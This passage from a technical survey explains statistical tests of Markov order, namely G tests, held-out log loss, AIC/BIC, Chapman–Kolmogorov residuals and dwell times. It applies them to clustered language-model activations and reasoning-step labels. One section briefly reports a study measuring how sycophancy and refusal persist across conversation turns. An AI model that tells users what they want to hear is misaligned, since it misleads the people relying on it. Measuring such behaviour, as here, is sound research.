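
Even when the test rejects the first-order model, the size of the effect suggests that the transition matrix is still useful. In the tutorial by von Wegner and Laufs, the test rejected the first-order model for a single 192-second recording, sampled at 250 Hz, with a p-value of about 4 × 10^−145. With 36 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a G of about 800. Dividing G by twice the 48,000 samples gives only 0.008 nats per transition, less than a third of the value for the A1/A2/B chain. By comparison, the published matrix implies that knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next from 1.38 nats to about 0.76.

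*Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* (von Wegner, Wiemers and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports memory beyond first order in both wakefulness and sleep, but its contribution was very small. The entropy rate of the real sequences, a measure of their unpredictability, did not differ significantly from that of first-order surrogates.

The amount of data can also change the test's result. In *Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep*, Wiemers, Laufs and von Wegner (2023) rejected the first-order model for every person when they used recordings of 105 to 210 seconds. They rejected it for only one person in 32 when they used segments of about one second containing sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of rhythmic activity. A one-second segment has about 240 samples. If its memory beyond first order were as strong as in the tutorial recording,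 it would add only about 4 to a statistic that averages around 36 by chance, so failing to reject the first-order model is weak evidence that the model is correct.

A first-order model can miss structure in a sequence even when memory beyond the current state is weak. The 2017 study found that the sample before the current one adds little to the prediction of the next, yet microstates recur in rhythms that the first-order matrix doesn't reproduce. EEG samples are also only four milliseconds apart, so the state usually repeats. Sentences in a language model's response are much larger steps, and the sentence before the current one could easily matter more.

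### Finding where the memory is

G tests the whole chain at once, but it is also the sum of separate contributions from each current state. In the invented trace, the entire 8.3 comes from state B, and in the A1/A2/B chain, all of G comes from A. Comparing these contributions is an easy way to find clusters that may combine different kinds of sentence.

Zhao, Makarov and Godec (2025), in *Towards Markov-State Holography*, examine individual transitions. For the transition from state j to state i, they calculate the probability that i comes next after each history of a given length leading up to j. They plot these probabilities in a histogram, weighting each history by how often it occurs. If the transition has no memory, every history gives the same probability and the histogram has a single bar.

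Zhao and colleagues' example has seven underlying states but only three visible ones: a, which is a single underlying state, and b and c, which each combine three. The chain moves between a and b and between b and c, but never between a and c. Transitions out of a and c therefore always lead to b, and their histograms have a single bar at 1. The histogram for the transition from b to c has two bars. Under Zhao and colleagues' transition probabilities, they are at 0.50 when the chain came from a and 0.71 when it came from c. The chain's next move therefore depends on where it came from only when it is in b.

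Repeating this with longer histories shows how far back the memory goes. If the histogram stops changing once the histories reach a certain length, states further back have little effect. In the seven-state example, this happens at about five steps. Zhao and colleagues prove that the histograms must converge if at least one visible state corresponds to a single underlying state. That condition seems unlikely to hold for clusters of language model contexts, although they note that the histograms converge in some systems without it.

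Zhao and colleagues also delete repeats before the analysis, so A A B becomes A B. This would turn the trace of the A1/A2/B chain into A B A B A B and remove all evidence of memory, because the memory is entirely in how long the chain stays in A. They recommend analysing those times separately, and they note that the method also works with the repeats left in. With repeats included, the transition from A to B has two bars for histories of one step, at 0.50 and 0.235, and a third appears for histories of two steps.

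The main practical difficulty is again the amount of data. With 12 clusters, each current state has 1,728 possible three-step histories. A probability near 0.5 estimated from only ten visits has a standard error of about 0.16, enough to spread a single bar across much of the histogram. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this spread around one value from separate peaks that change with the length of the history, which are evidence of hidden states. Comparing the histograms with those of count-preserving surrogates would make the judgement less subjective.

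Finding that history doesn't help to predict the next cluster doesn't prove that a state has no memory. Two kinds of sentence in the same cluster could be equally likely to lead to each next cluster but lead to different kinds of sentence within it, so the difference would appear only one step later. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the history also helps to predict states two or more steps ahead.

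## Comparing predictions with longer-memory models

A count-based test can detect memory too weak to matter, so it is often more useful to measure how much looking further back improves predictions of the next cluster state. Researchers do this by fitting models with different amounts of memory to some traces and comparing their log loss on others.

### Held-out comparison step by step

The researcher first divides whole responses into a training set and a test set, because splitting individual transitions at random would put neighbouring sentences from the same response in both sets. The researcher should also fit the clustering on the training responses alone, then use the fixed cluster centres to label the test responses.

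Next, the researcher estimates models of order zero, one and two from the training counts. Each model needs a little smoothing, because a single test transition with an estimated probability of zero would make the loss infinite. For the second-order model, a sensible choice is to pull each row towards the matching first-order row:

P(i | k, j) = (n(k, j, i) + c × P(i | j)) / (n(k, j) + c)

Here n(k, j) is the number of times j followed k with another state after it, and c is a constant. If c is 10 and n(k, j) is 2, the first-order row gets five-sixths of the weight.

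Finally, the researcher scores all three models on the same test transitions, starting with the third state of each trace, since the second-order model can't predict anything earlier. How much the difference in scores varies from response to response shows how precise the average difference is.

For the merged A1/A2/B chain from the previous sections, unlimited training data would give these losses:

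| States used | Log loss (nats per transition) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | |
| Current | 0.475 | 0.079 |
| Last two | 0.449 | 0.026 |
| Last three | 0.446 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.446 | 0.0002 |

The gain of 0.026 is the conditional mutual information calculated earlier. Although this sequence has no finite order, a second-order model captures nearly all of its memory.

With limited data, estimation error raises held-out loss more for models with more rows. As a rule of thumb, each free probability estimated from N transitions adds about 1/(2N) nats. With 12 clusters and 10,000 transitions, the second-order model's extra probabilities raise its loss by about 0.073 nats relative to the first-order model. If the true memory lowers the loss by less than that, the second-order model will usually predict worse than the first-order model unless smoothing reduces the estimation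 error.

If the second-order model predicts held-out data better than the first-order model, that is good evidence that the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. A worse result may only mean that there was too little training data. Repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of training data helps to show whether this is the reason. If the second-order model's disadvantage keeps shrinking, it may well predict better than the first-order model with more data.

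### AIC and BIC

Researchers can also compare orders without holding out any data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and BIC both add a penalty for the number of free parameters, d:

AIC = −2 × log likelihood + 2 × d

BIC = −2 × log likelihood + d × ln N

The model with the lowest score wins. With K states, a model of order k has K^k × (K − 1) free parameters:

| Order | 4 states | 12 states |
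|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 132 |
| 2 | 48 | 1,584 |
| 3 | 192 | 19,008 |

AIC roughly estimates which model would predict new data better. BIC instead approximates the probability of the data under a given order, averaged over all the transition probabilities the chain might have. Its penalty comes from this approximation (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025).

With four states, the second-order model has 36 extra parameters. It must therefore reduce the log loss on the fitted data by more than this amount per transition:

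AIC: 36 / N

BIC: 18 × ln N / N

With 1,000 transitions, AIC selects the second-order model only if it gains more than 0.036 nats per transition. BIC requires 0.124 nats, which is almost five times the memory in the A1/A2/B chain. When BIC selects the first-order model on a small sample, it is therefore weak evidence that the sequence is first order. X measured a gain of 0.0106 nats on held-out data in a benchmark with four clusters. With a gain of that size, BIC would need roughly 16,500 transitions to select the second-order model, and AIC would need about 3,400.

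With 12 clusters and 1,000 transitions, BIC requires a gain of 5.0 nats. But nobody can be more than ln 12, or 2.48 nats, uncertain about which of 12 states comes next, so no possible gain is large enough. BIC will choose the first-order model whatever the data look like, and this remains true up to about 2,300 transitions. Even with 10,000, the required gain is 0.67 nats. (Counting only the rows that occur in the data lowers these thresholds.)

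*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses AIC to test the Markov order of AI agents' steps, so its test would choose a second-order model over a first-order one on much weaker evidence than a BIC test would require.

### What BIC's consistency does and doesn't guarantee

The usual argument for BIC is that it selects the true order given enough data. Csiszár and Shields (2000) proved this for chains of finite order in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*. They showed that as the data grow, the order with the lowest BIC eventually matches the true order and continues to match it. Earlier proofs had required the researcher to set a maximum order in advance. AIC has no such guarantee, and *Markov Chain Order Estimation and Relative Entropy* (2009) describes it as inconsistent.

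This theorem doesn't give a sufficient sample size. *Non Asymptotic Performance of Some Markov Chains Order Estimators* (2012) notes that BIC performs rather poorly on relatively small samples, and that the sample size needed is likely to grow considerably with the number of states and the order.

A more basic problem is that clustered sequences usually have no finite order. For a process with infinite memory, the order that BIC selects grows without limit as the sample grows, according to *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013). In the A1/A2/B chain, BIC would typically select order one up to about 200 transitions, order two up to about 5,700 and order three up to about 240,000. The selected order therefore depends on the sample size as well as the chain, so it is hard to interpret without the number of transitions.

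### Memory that a second-order table misses

Comparing only first- and second-order models can miss strong dependence on earlier states. Suppose a sequence has two equally common states, and each state matches the one three steps earlier with probability 0.9. The last two states do not help predict the next, so models of order zero, one and two all have a loss of 0.693 nats, while a third-order model has a loss of 0.325 nats. *Two new Markov order estimators* calls this the "flat spot" problem. A procedure that raises the order until the loss stops improving would stop too early in this case.

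Fitting a Markov chain of every higher order quickly becomes impractical. Yan and colleagues used sequences of 192 tokens in their experiments with artificial Markov chains. With eight possible tokens, they could not estimate a chain beyond order three from a single sequence, and they had to cut the vocabulary to two tokens to reach order ten. Other kinds of model can use a longer history without a separate row of transition probabilities for every possible history.

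**Variable-length Markov models** use longer histories only where they help. The fitting procedure typically grows a tree of histories, then removes the branches that don't improve predictions. *Large Sample Properties of Higher Order Markov Models* (2026) traces the idea to Rissanen in 1983.

Suppose there are 12 clusters, and history matters only in the verification cluster, where the next state depends on whether the current run of verification has lasted one, two, three or at least four steps. A full fourth-order table needs 20,736 rows to represent this dependence, while a variable-length model needs 45. A second-order table can't represent it, even with 144 rows.

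These models are less efficient when an isolated earlier step matters, because a branch must include every step in between. Mixture transition models instead let each chosen past step contribute separately to the prediction. *hdMTD* (2025), which presents software for fitting them, gives an example with a two-state series. Among full Markov chains of orders one to six, order two had the best BIC, but a procedure that selects individual past steps identified the sixth step back as potentially relevant. A full sixth-order chain has 64 free parameters, compared with four for order two, so it would have the better BIC only if the sixth step improved predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for 60 more parameters.

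**Hidden Markov models** can retain information indefinitely, so the next symbol may depend on the distant past, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes. Here the observed symbols are the cluster states. After each one, the hidden Markov model updates its probabilities for the current latent state and uses them to predict the next cluster state.

Suppose that each stretch of a response begins in cluster D or E with equal probability. It then enters C, which it leaves with probability 0.1 at every step. It ends in F if it began in D, and in G if it began in E, and then a new stretch begins. At each ending, a predictor that uses the starting cluster has an average log loss 0.693 nats lower than one that uses only the current cluster. Because a stretch lasts 12 steps on average, the difference is 0.058 nats per transition.

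A second-order model's context includes the starting state, D or E, only if C lasted a single step. This happens one time in ten, so the model gains just 0.006 nats. Even a fifth-order model achieves only about a third of the possible gain. A hidden Markov model achieves all of it by using two latent states for C, one for stretches that began in D and one for those that began in E. It can also reproduce the A1/A2/B chain exactly with three latent states.

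A hidden Markov model with M latent states and K cluster states has M(M − 1) + M(K − 1) free parameters. With 20 latent states and 12 clusters, it has 600, compared with 1,584 for a second-order chain. The usual fitting method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, alternates between estimating the latent states and updating the probabilities. It can converge to a poor solution, so researchers should run it from several starting points.

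Small neural sequence predictors, such as a recurrent network or a small transformer, can learn patterns that would require a huge number of latent states in a hidden Markov model. For example, a language model might pass through a sequence of five clusters while working through one case of a proof, then repeat that sequence for the next case. With 12 clusters there are 248,832 possible sequences of five, and the hidden Markov model's latent state would have to encode which one had occurred. A transformer can instead learn a general rule for copying the earlier sequence.

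Nesting can create a similar problem. With two kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, a model has to distinguish 2,047 possible sequences of open brackets. If clusters reflected similar nesting in code or proofs, a neural predictor might detect it even if a hidden Markov model of reasonable size would not.

The neural predictor should receive only the same sequence of cluster states as the other models. If it also received the activation vectors, a better score might come from information in the current vector rather than from memory. Researchers also need a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. The network may fail to outperform the first-order matrix because it had too little data. Even if it predicts better, the score alone doesn't show what information from earlier states the network uses.

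Such different models are difficult to compare by parameter count, but held-out log loss works for all of them. The whole procedure is also worth checking on simulated data, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) provides a good template. It compares first-order tables, longer tables, hidden Markov models fitted with Baum–Welch and pretrained language models on sequences from known hidden Markov models. The ideal prediction is known at every position, so the comparison shows how far each method falls short with a given amount of data. A researcher with 500 traces could simulate 500 more from a process with known memory and see which models detect it.

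### Reasoning steps labelled by role

Several studies have compared Markov orders on sequences from language models, but most did not cluster activation vectors. In PRISM, Chang and colleagues also grouped the activation vectors within each reasoning step, but they compared orders using only the four role labels described earlier, such as computation and verification.

The study covered four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The second-order chain had the lowest BIC in every case except Nvidia's Nemotron on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the first-order chain did slightly better. The AIME runs were the smallest in the study, and Nemotron's contained about 12,000 labelled steps each. In a run of that size, a second-order chain has to improve the log-likelihood by about 0.014 nats per transition to get a lower BIC. The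 exception therefore doesn't show that Nemotron's steps had no memory beyond the current step.

The published transition probabilities show one case where the next step depends on more than the current one. The first-order probability of moving from verification to a final answer is 0.124. In the second-order table, it is 0.506 if the step before the verification was a final answer and 0.056 if it was a computation. This makes sense, because a model that has already given an answer and checked it will often state the answer again.

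These figures are averages over models and datasets. Treating them as a single chain gives a second-order gain of roughly 0.06 nats per transition, more than twice that of the A1/A2/B chain. This rough estimate suggests that the memory is large enough to matter. A BIC preference for second order doesn't rule out longer memory, because with 30,000 transitions, BIC would prefer a third-order model only if it gained another 0.025 nats per transition.

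### Behaviour in earlier turns of a conversation

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied whole turns of a conversation rather than reasoning steps. Its two states record whether an answer showed a certain behaviour. The behaviours were hallucination (defined broadly as a wrong answer), refusal, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers labelled answers by matching words and phrases, and a manual check found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

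For three open models and six datasets, they measured the influence of the turn k steps back as

Δk = P(behaviour | it occurred in all of the last k turns) − P(behaviour | it occurred in the last k − 1 turns but not in the one before)

For the most recent turn, Δ1 ranges from 0.12 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, to 0.59 on Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that models should refuse. On Do-Not-Answer, the probability of a refusal is 0.89 after a refusal and 0.30 after a non-refusal. The effect drops sharply for turns two and three steps back but remains positive, so Simhi and colleagues conclude that the most recent turn matters most and earlier ones still have some influence.

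Another measure, Γk, is the average increase in the probability assigned to the observed state when the history grows from k − 1 turns to k. The second and third turns back had only a mild effect on it. If the probabilities are estimated from the same conversations used for the average, Γk will almost never be negative, even for a first-order chain, so small positive values are weak evidence of longer memory. Δk is more informative because it can be negative.

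The conversations consisted of similar questions placed next to each other. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average Δ1 fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Part of the apparent influence of earlier turns may therefore come from a shared topic, which would act much like a latent state.

### Surprisal levels in detecting machine-written text

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, used k-means on a single number for each token. This number is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that another language model, GPT2-Large, gave it. Their detector sorts the surprisals into a few levels, builds a transition matrix for a passage and checks whether the matrix is closer to those of human-written or machine-written text.

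They measured the detector's accuracy by AUROC, for which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With six surprisal levels, accuracy fell as the order rose:

| Order | 300 reference passages of each kind | 1,200 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 64.7 | 73.0 |

Chen and Khisti attribute the decline to sparse counts, which seems right. A fourth-order chain with six levels has 7,776 possible transitions, but each test passage contained only 100 to 200 tokens. More reference text helps the fourth-order model a lot but can't make up for a short test passage.

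First order is the best choice for this detector, even though surprisal levels don't form an exactly first-order chain. When Chen and Khisti estimated first- and second-order models on reference text and scored them on test text, the second-order model predicted slightly better. The gain was 0.0053 nats per token for text from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.0031 for human text, after conversion from bits. In short passages, the second-order model's extra noise outweighs this gain.

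### Comparisons on activation vectors

The evidence from activation vectors themselves is more limited. X's held-out comparison used k-means clusters, but in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Harrasse and colleagues studied reasoning in full-sized language models, and first-order models had better BIC scores than second-order ones in the large majority of their runs with reasoning models, but their latent states come from a fitting procedure that assumes a first-order chain, which may favour the first-order model.

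The strength of the BIC result also depends on the size of the dataset. The reasoning models used the equivalent of about five equally common states, and with five states the second-order model has 80 extra parameters. If responses averaged 20 sentences, the 500 problems in MATH-500 would supply about 10,000 transitions, and BIC would favor the second-order model only if it gained more than 0.037 nats per transition. BIC could easily miss memory as strong as that in the A1/A2/B chain. The 7,473 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, would supply about 150,000 transitions and lower the threshold to 0.003 nats, so a preference for the first-order model there would be much stronger evidence that the previous state adds little.

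## Checking predictions over several steps and dwell times

The tests so far measure how well a model predicts the next state. Longer forecasts, such as the waiting times in the first section, reuse the one-step probabilities many times. A direct check compares these forecasts with where traces actually are several steps later and how long they stay in each state. Harrasse and colleagues ran the several-step check on reasoning models, and how much it proves depends on what these checks can miss.

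### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

If a sequence is a first-order Markov chain with transition matrix T, then Tⁿ gives the transition probabilities n steps ahead. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares these powers with matrices estimated directly from counts in the data. For two steps, the researcher counts how often state j appears two positions after state i, for every pair of states i and j (including i = j), regardless of the state in between.

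The merged A1/A2/B chain from the earlier sections fails this test. In its first-order matrix, A repeats with probability 0.68 and B always returns to A, so the predicted chance of being in A two steps after A is 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.782. The true chance happens to be 0.84 from both A1 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) and A2 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1).

| From | to A, squared matrix | to A, true | to B, squared matrix | to B, true |
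|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.782 | 0.84 | 0.218 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

A normalized residual reduces the comparison to one number:

residual = ‖T² − T₂‖ / ‖T₂‖

Here T₂ is the counted two-step matrix, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the A1/A2/B chain, the residual is 0.267/1.110, or about 0.24.

This number is hard to interpret alone. Sampling error makes it positive even for a true first-order chain, and a state that hardly ever occurs counts as much as a common one. It is also a poor measure of how much memory there is. In the process described in the previous section, each stretch goes from cluster D through C to F, or from E through C to G. The memory in this process amounts to 0.058 nats per transition, twice as much as in the A1/A2/B chain. But its two-step residual is only about 0.05, because the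 start and end of a stretch are usually much more than two steps apart.

Checking several horizons therefore makes sense. In the earlier example, two states are equally common, and each state matches the one three steps before it with probability 0.9. All one-step and two-step transition probabilities are 0.5, so the two-step residual is zero. At three steps, the matrix still predicts 0.5, but the actual probability of a match is 0.9.

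A sequence can pass this check at every horizon without being Markov. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, writes down both results, then writes heads if they matched and tails if they didn't, and keeps repeating this. Any two symbols are independent, however far apart they are, so every power of the transition matrix gives the right probabilities for its horizon. But the first two symbols in each group of three determine the third. A second-order model would lower the log loss by 0.057 nats per transition, even without knowing where the groups begin.

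The test shows whether the matrix makes correct forecasts from the current state at the horizons tested. Some users only need those forecasts to be correct.

### Longer lags and implied timescales

Researchers in molecular simulation have the longest experience with this problem. They simulate a protein's motion, cluster the shapes it takes, and count transitions between clusters. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collect separate and often conflicting opinions on this practice after two decades of development. A cluster of protein shapes, like a cluster of activation vectors, loses the Markov property when its members have different futures.

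The usual remedy is to lengthen the lag, the time between the two states that make up a counted transition. Over a longer lag, the molecule has more time to move around inside its cluster, so its exact starting shape has less influence on where it ends up. Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, state the condition for each cluster as

relaxation time ≪ lag ≪ exit time

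The relaxation time is how long it takes until the molecule's location in the cluster no longer depends on where it started, and the exit time is how long the molecule then takes to leave.

Implied timescales help researchers choose the lag. A transition matrix always has one eigenvalue equal to 1. The others control how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, since each contribution shrinks by a factor λ per lag. The implied timescale of an eigenvalue λ at lag τ is

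t = −τ / ln λ

It is the time in which the contribution falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size. In a Markov chain, doubling the lag squares λ, so t stays the same. Researchers therefore estimate the matrix at several lags and look for the point where the timescales stop changing. (The formula needs a positive eigenvalue. The two-state matrix for the A1/A2/B chain has −0.32, which reflects alternation between A and B.)

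Aristoff and colleagues give a small model that can be solved exactly. Eight positions lie in a row, and at every step a walker moves left, moves right or stays put with probability 1/3 each. At either end it stays with probability 2/3. Merging neighbouring pairs gives four clusters, and the slowest implied timescale then depends on the lag like this:

| Lag in steps | Slowest implied timescale in steps |
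|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 18.5 |
| True value | 19.2 |

At a lag of one step, the clusters appear to mix twice as fast as they really do. A walker that has just entered a cluster is near the border and likely to go back, but the matrix treats it as equally likely to be in either position. The ordinary one-step matrix also underestimates the average trip from the first cluster to the last, giving 36 steps instead of the 60 calculated from the probabilities that Aristoff and colleagues derive.

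A levelling curve is a rough guide. Gregory Bowman, a contributor to the roundtable, uses it mostly to rule out very bad models. Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang, two other contributors, warn against treating long timescales as a sign of quality. In their experience, when a neural network's clusters give timescales ten or more times longer than a conventional model's, the network has often overfitted.

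### What a longer lag costs

The A1/A2/B chain is an extreme example of both the benefit and the cost of keeping only every second state. The chance of being in B two steps later is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from A1 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from A2. Because these chances are equal, the lumpability condition holds for the thinned sequence, and the merged sequence is exactly Markov. They are equal because the two chances of leaving A, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to one. With most other numbers, thinning would bring the merged sequence closer to Markov without making it exactly Markov. But B never lasts more than one step, so the thinned sequence misses half of all visits to B.

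Molecular researchers face the same trade-off. In his contribution to the roundtable, Zuckerman notes that standard practice can lead to lags of around 100 nanoseconds, long enough to miss the rapid events that explain how a molecule changes shape. Aristoff and colleagues point out that a longer lag also generally increases the measured waiting time, the time until the first observed arrival in a target state, because the molecule can enter and leave that state between two observations. For some sets of clusters, no single lag satisfies both parts of their condition.

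They recommend instead keeping the lag short and using two matrices. One describes the system at equilibrium, and the other describes only trips from a chosen start to a chosen target, with each arrival sent straight back to the start. With unlimited, correctly weighted data, the second matrix gives the exact average travel time for any clusters and any lag, without assuming the Markov property. O'Connor and Huang prefer to model the memory explicitly. In their closing remarks, Zuckerman and Antonia Mey also doubt that longer lags are always the best way to capture slow effects.

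Language models allow a narrower choice of lags. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a situation in which the method would work well. Its theory assumes that reasoning steps form dense clusters of nearly equivalent statements and that the hard steps between clusters are very improbable, so a response spends a long time in one cluster before moving to another. In the experiments by Harrasse and colleagues, visits to a latent state lasted between about two and nine sentences on average in most of the settings they report for mathematics questions. A lag well below that can hardly be more than two or three sentences, and even a lag of two would skip half of the single-sentence remarks.

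### Are dwell times geometric?

A first-order chain also makes a definite prediction about dwell times. If a state repeats with probability p, the chance that a visit lasts exactly d steps is

P(d) = p^(d−1) × (1 − p)

This is the geometric distribution, with mean 1/(1 − p). It arises because the chance of leaving is the same at every step, however long the visit has lasted.

Checking the mean dwell time alone isn't enough, because a first-order matrix can match it and still get the distribution wrong. In the A1/A2/B chain, visits to A last 3.125 steps on average, exactly as the first-order matrix predicts (1/0.32). But the matrix predicts too few very short and very long visits. Half of all visits last a single step, compared with a predicted 32%, and 6.7% last ten steps or more, compared with a predicted 3.1%.

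A simple test is to estimate the chance of leaving a state separately for each length of stay. The estimate for length d is the share of visits that end after d steps, among those that lasted at least d steps and whose next step was observed. For A, the estimates are 0.5, 0.32, 0.235 and so on, whereas a first-order chain would give 0.32 at every length. A visit still under way when the response stops is included at each length where its next step was observed, but it never counts as having ended.

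Mingione, Lagona and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression*, turn this into a regression. They study air pollution at a busy junction in Bergen, Norway, which switches between a low-pollution and a high-pollution state, and they model the chance of leaving a state as

g(chance of leaving after d steps) = β₀ + β₁ × d

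The function g keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. If β₁ is zero, the chance of leaving is constant and dwell times are geometric, so testing whether β₁ differs from zero tests the prediction. A negative β₁ means the chance of leaving a state falls the longer it lasts, as with A. The regression uses far fewer parameters than estimating a separate probability for every length of stay, but it can miss a chance of leaving that rises and then falls.

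For a sequence with only two states, the dwell-time test is closely related to comparing first- and second-order models. When the current state is A, the previous state shows whether the visit to A has just begun or has already lasted at least two steps. A second-order model therefore distinguishes the first step of a visit from all later ones, while the dwell-time test also distinguishes the later steps from one another.

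A sequence can have geometric dwell times without being Markov, because where it goes next can still depend on its earlier history. In the process with clusters D to G, the chance of leaving C is 0.1 at every step, so its dwell times are geometric. Only the choice between F and G depends on the earlier history. Mingione and colleagues assume that the destination doesn't depend on how long the visit lasted or on anything before it. For a language model, that assumption needs to be tested separately.

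### A two-step check on reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues compare four base models with versions trained for reasoning. They pair Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. All the models answer questions from three mathematics datasets and from MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge.

For each sentence, a small network called CEBRA compresses the activation vector at the last token. During training, the network learns to place neighbouring sentences of a response close together. Harrasse and colleagues then fit a switching model to the compressed vectors z:

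P(next latent state is j | current latent state is i) = T(i, j)

next z = A(s) × current z + b(s) + noise

Each latent state s has its own matrix A(s) and offset b(s), which describe how the vectors move from one sentence to the next in that state. The fitting procedure alternates between computing the probability of every latent state at every sentence, using the whole trace, and updating the movement rules and T to match. At the end, it assigns each sentence its most probable latent state.

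Harrasse and colleagues test the resulting sequences in two ways. First, they compare the normalized two-step residual with that of randomly reordered sequences with the same state frequencies. The reasoning models' residuals lie mostly well below the shuffled ones, and those of the base models are more scattered. Second, they use the BIC comparison from the previous section, which mostly favoured first order for the reasoning models. They give neither the number of runs nor the size of the BIC differences. They conclude that a first-order process describes the latent states adequately.

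The comparison with shuffled sequences doesn't support this conclusion very well. Shuffled sequences are order zero, so every row of both T² and T₂ roughly matches the overall state frequencies. They therefore also satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation, apart from sampling noise. A smaller residual in a real sequence means only that its violation is small compared with that noise.

The strength of this evidence depends on the amount of data. With five equally common states and N transitions, the noise gives a shuffled sequence a residual of about √(20/N), which is 0.45 for 100 transitions and 0.045 for 10,000. A real sequence with a residual below 0.045 has two-step probabilities very close to those of a first-order chain, but a residual just below 0.45 proves little. Harrasse and colleagues don't state how many transitions they used for each comparison.

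Strong memory can go undetected even in a fairly large sample. In samples of up to roughly 2,500 transitions, the process with clusters D to G would typically have a smaller residual than its shuffled version.

Dividing by the norm of T₂ also makes the residual smaller for persistent chains. If six equally common states each repeat with probability 0.77, similar to the averages for the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B, the norm of the two-step matrix is 1.54. After shuffling, it is 1. The same absolute error therefore gives a residual 35% smaller in the real sequence than in the shuffled one. For three states that repeat with probability 0.78, similar to the base version of the same model, the residual is only about 15% smaller. Some of the contrast between reasoning and base models could come from this division.

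The labels also come from a first-order model that uses neighbouring sentences to settle ambiguous cases, which could smooth away the irregularities that a test of T should find. Labelling errors can have the opposite effect, because a wrong label in the middle of a visit splits it in two and makes a true first-order chain look as if it had memory. It isn't obvious which effect is larger here.

A better comparison would be to simulate traces from the fitted switching model, label them with the same procedure, and check whether the real residual is larger than the simulated ones. Repeating this with a second-order process would show whether the procedure could detect second-order memory. The BIC check tests for second-order memory directly, but it uses the same labels and can miss real memory in a small dataset.

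### What the controls rule out

Harrasse and colleagues ran several controls, mainly to test whether the difference between base and reasoning models is real. In one, they varied the strength of a prior they added to the transition counts to encourage persistence, and also removed it. Across all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the effective number of states never changed by more than 0.10 and the difference between base and reasoning models remained, so the prior didn't create the persistence. In fact, their published formula adds the same constant to every entry in a row, which would tend to make a persistent state slightly less persistent.

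They also retrained the CEBRA network on randomly chosen pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same response instead of neighbouring ones. Training on neighbours had clearly affected some results. For the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the average chance of staying in the same state fell from 0.74 to 0.50 with the random pairs. But the reasoning models remained more persistent than the base models in all 12 settings. The difference also remained when the comparison included only questions that both versions answered correctly.

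Another control shuffled the sentences of each response before fitting the switching model. For the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the average visit to a latent state fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. In every tabulated setting, the switching model predicted the next vector better than a single linear rule before shuffling and worse after. This is good evidence that the latent states depend on the order of the sentences and not just on which vectors occur. However, shuffling destroys both first-order and second-order memory, so this control can't show which of the two the original sequences had.

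Visits in the shuffled responses last 3.04 sentences on average, which raises a doubt about the labels. If five latent states were equally common and their order were random, the average would be just 1.25. Either one or two states dominate the shuffled responses, or the labelling procedure itself creates runs, in which case it could also lengthen runs in real text.

These controls don't replace a test at longer horizons. Harrasse and colleagues report the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of T in absolute value, which averages 0.20 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 for the reasoning version. If the second eigenvalue is positive, the implied timescales are about 4.5 and 9.5 sentences. These timescales come from a lag of one sentence, so they could still rise at longer lags, as in the eight-position example. The average length of a visit is also not enough to tell whether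 dwell times are geometric. Testing longer lags and the distribution of dwell times would need only the labelled sequences the study already produced.

### The limit set by short traces

Carson and Reisizadeh fit a similar switching model to eight language models from a wider range of families, but their traces are much shorter. Their main dataset has about 40,000 transitions between sentences in roughly 9,800 traces, or about four per trace. A trace with four transitions has three pairs of states two steps apart, one pair four steps apart, and none farther apart.

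Pooling the traces would give about 30,000 two-step pairs, plenty for a Chapman–Kolmogorov test with four states. But each trace is only five sentences long, so even with more of them we couldn't test predictions ten sentences ahead. A dwell-time test would cover only the first few steps, because a visit that lasts five sentences fills the whole trace and we never see it end. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded transitions in which the vector barely moved, to get cleaner traces. The latent state probably stayed the same in many of these transitions, so leaving them out would make visits look shorter than they were.

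In their main result, a single linear rule predicts the next activation vector with an R² of about 0.51, and a switching model with four latent states reaches about 0.68 on held-out traces. In a separate comparison of variants, the full model reaches 0.74, and a version with the same compression but only one state reaches 0.58. The improvement suggests that the vectors move in several distinct ways, or at least that one linear rule is too simple.

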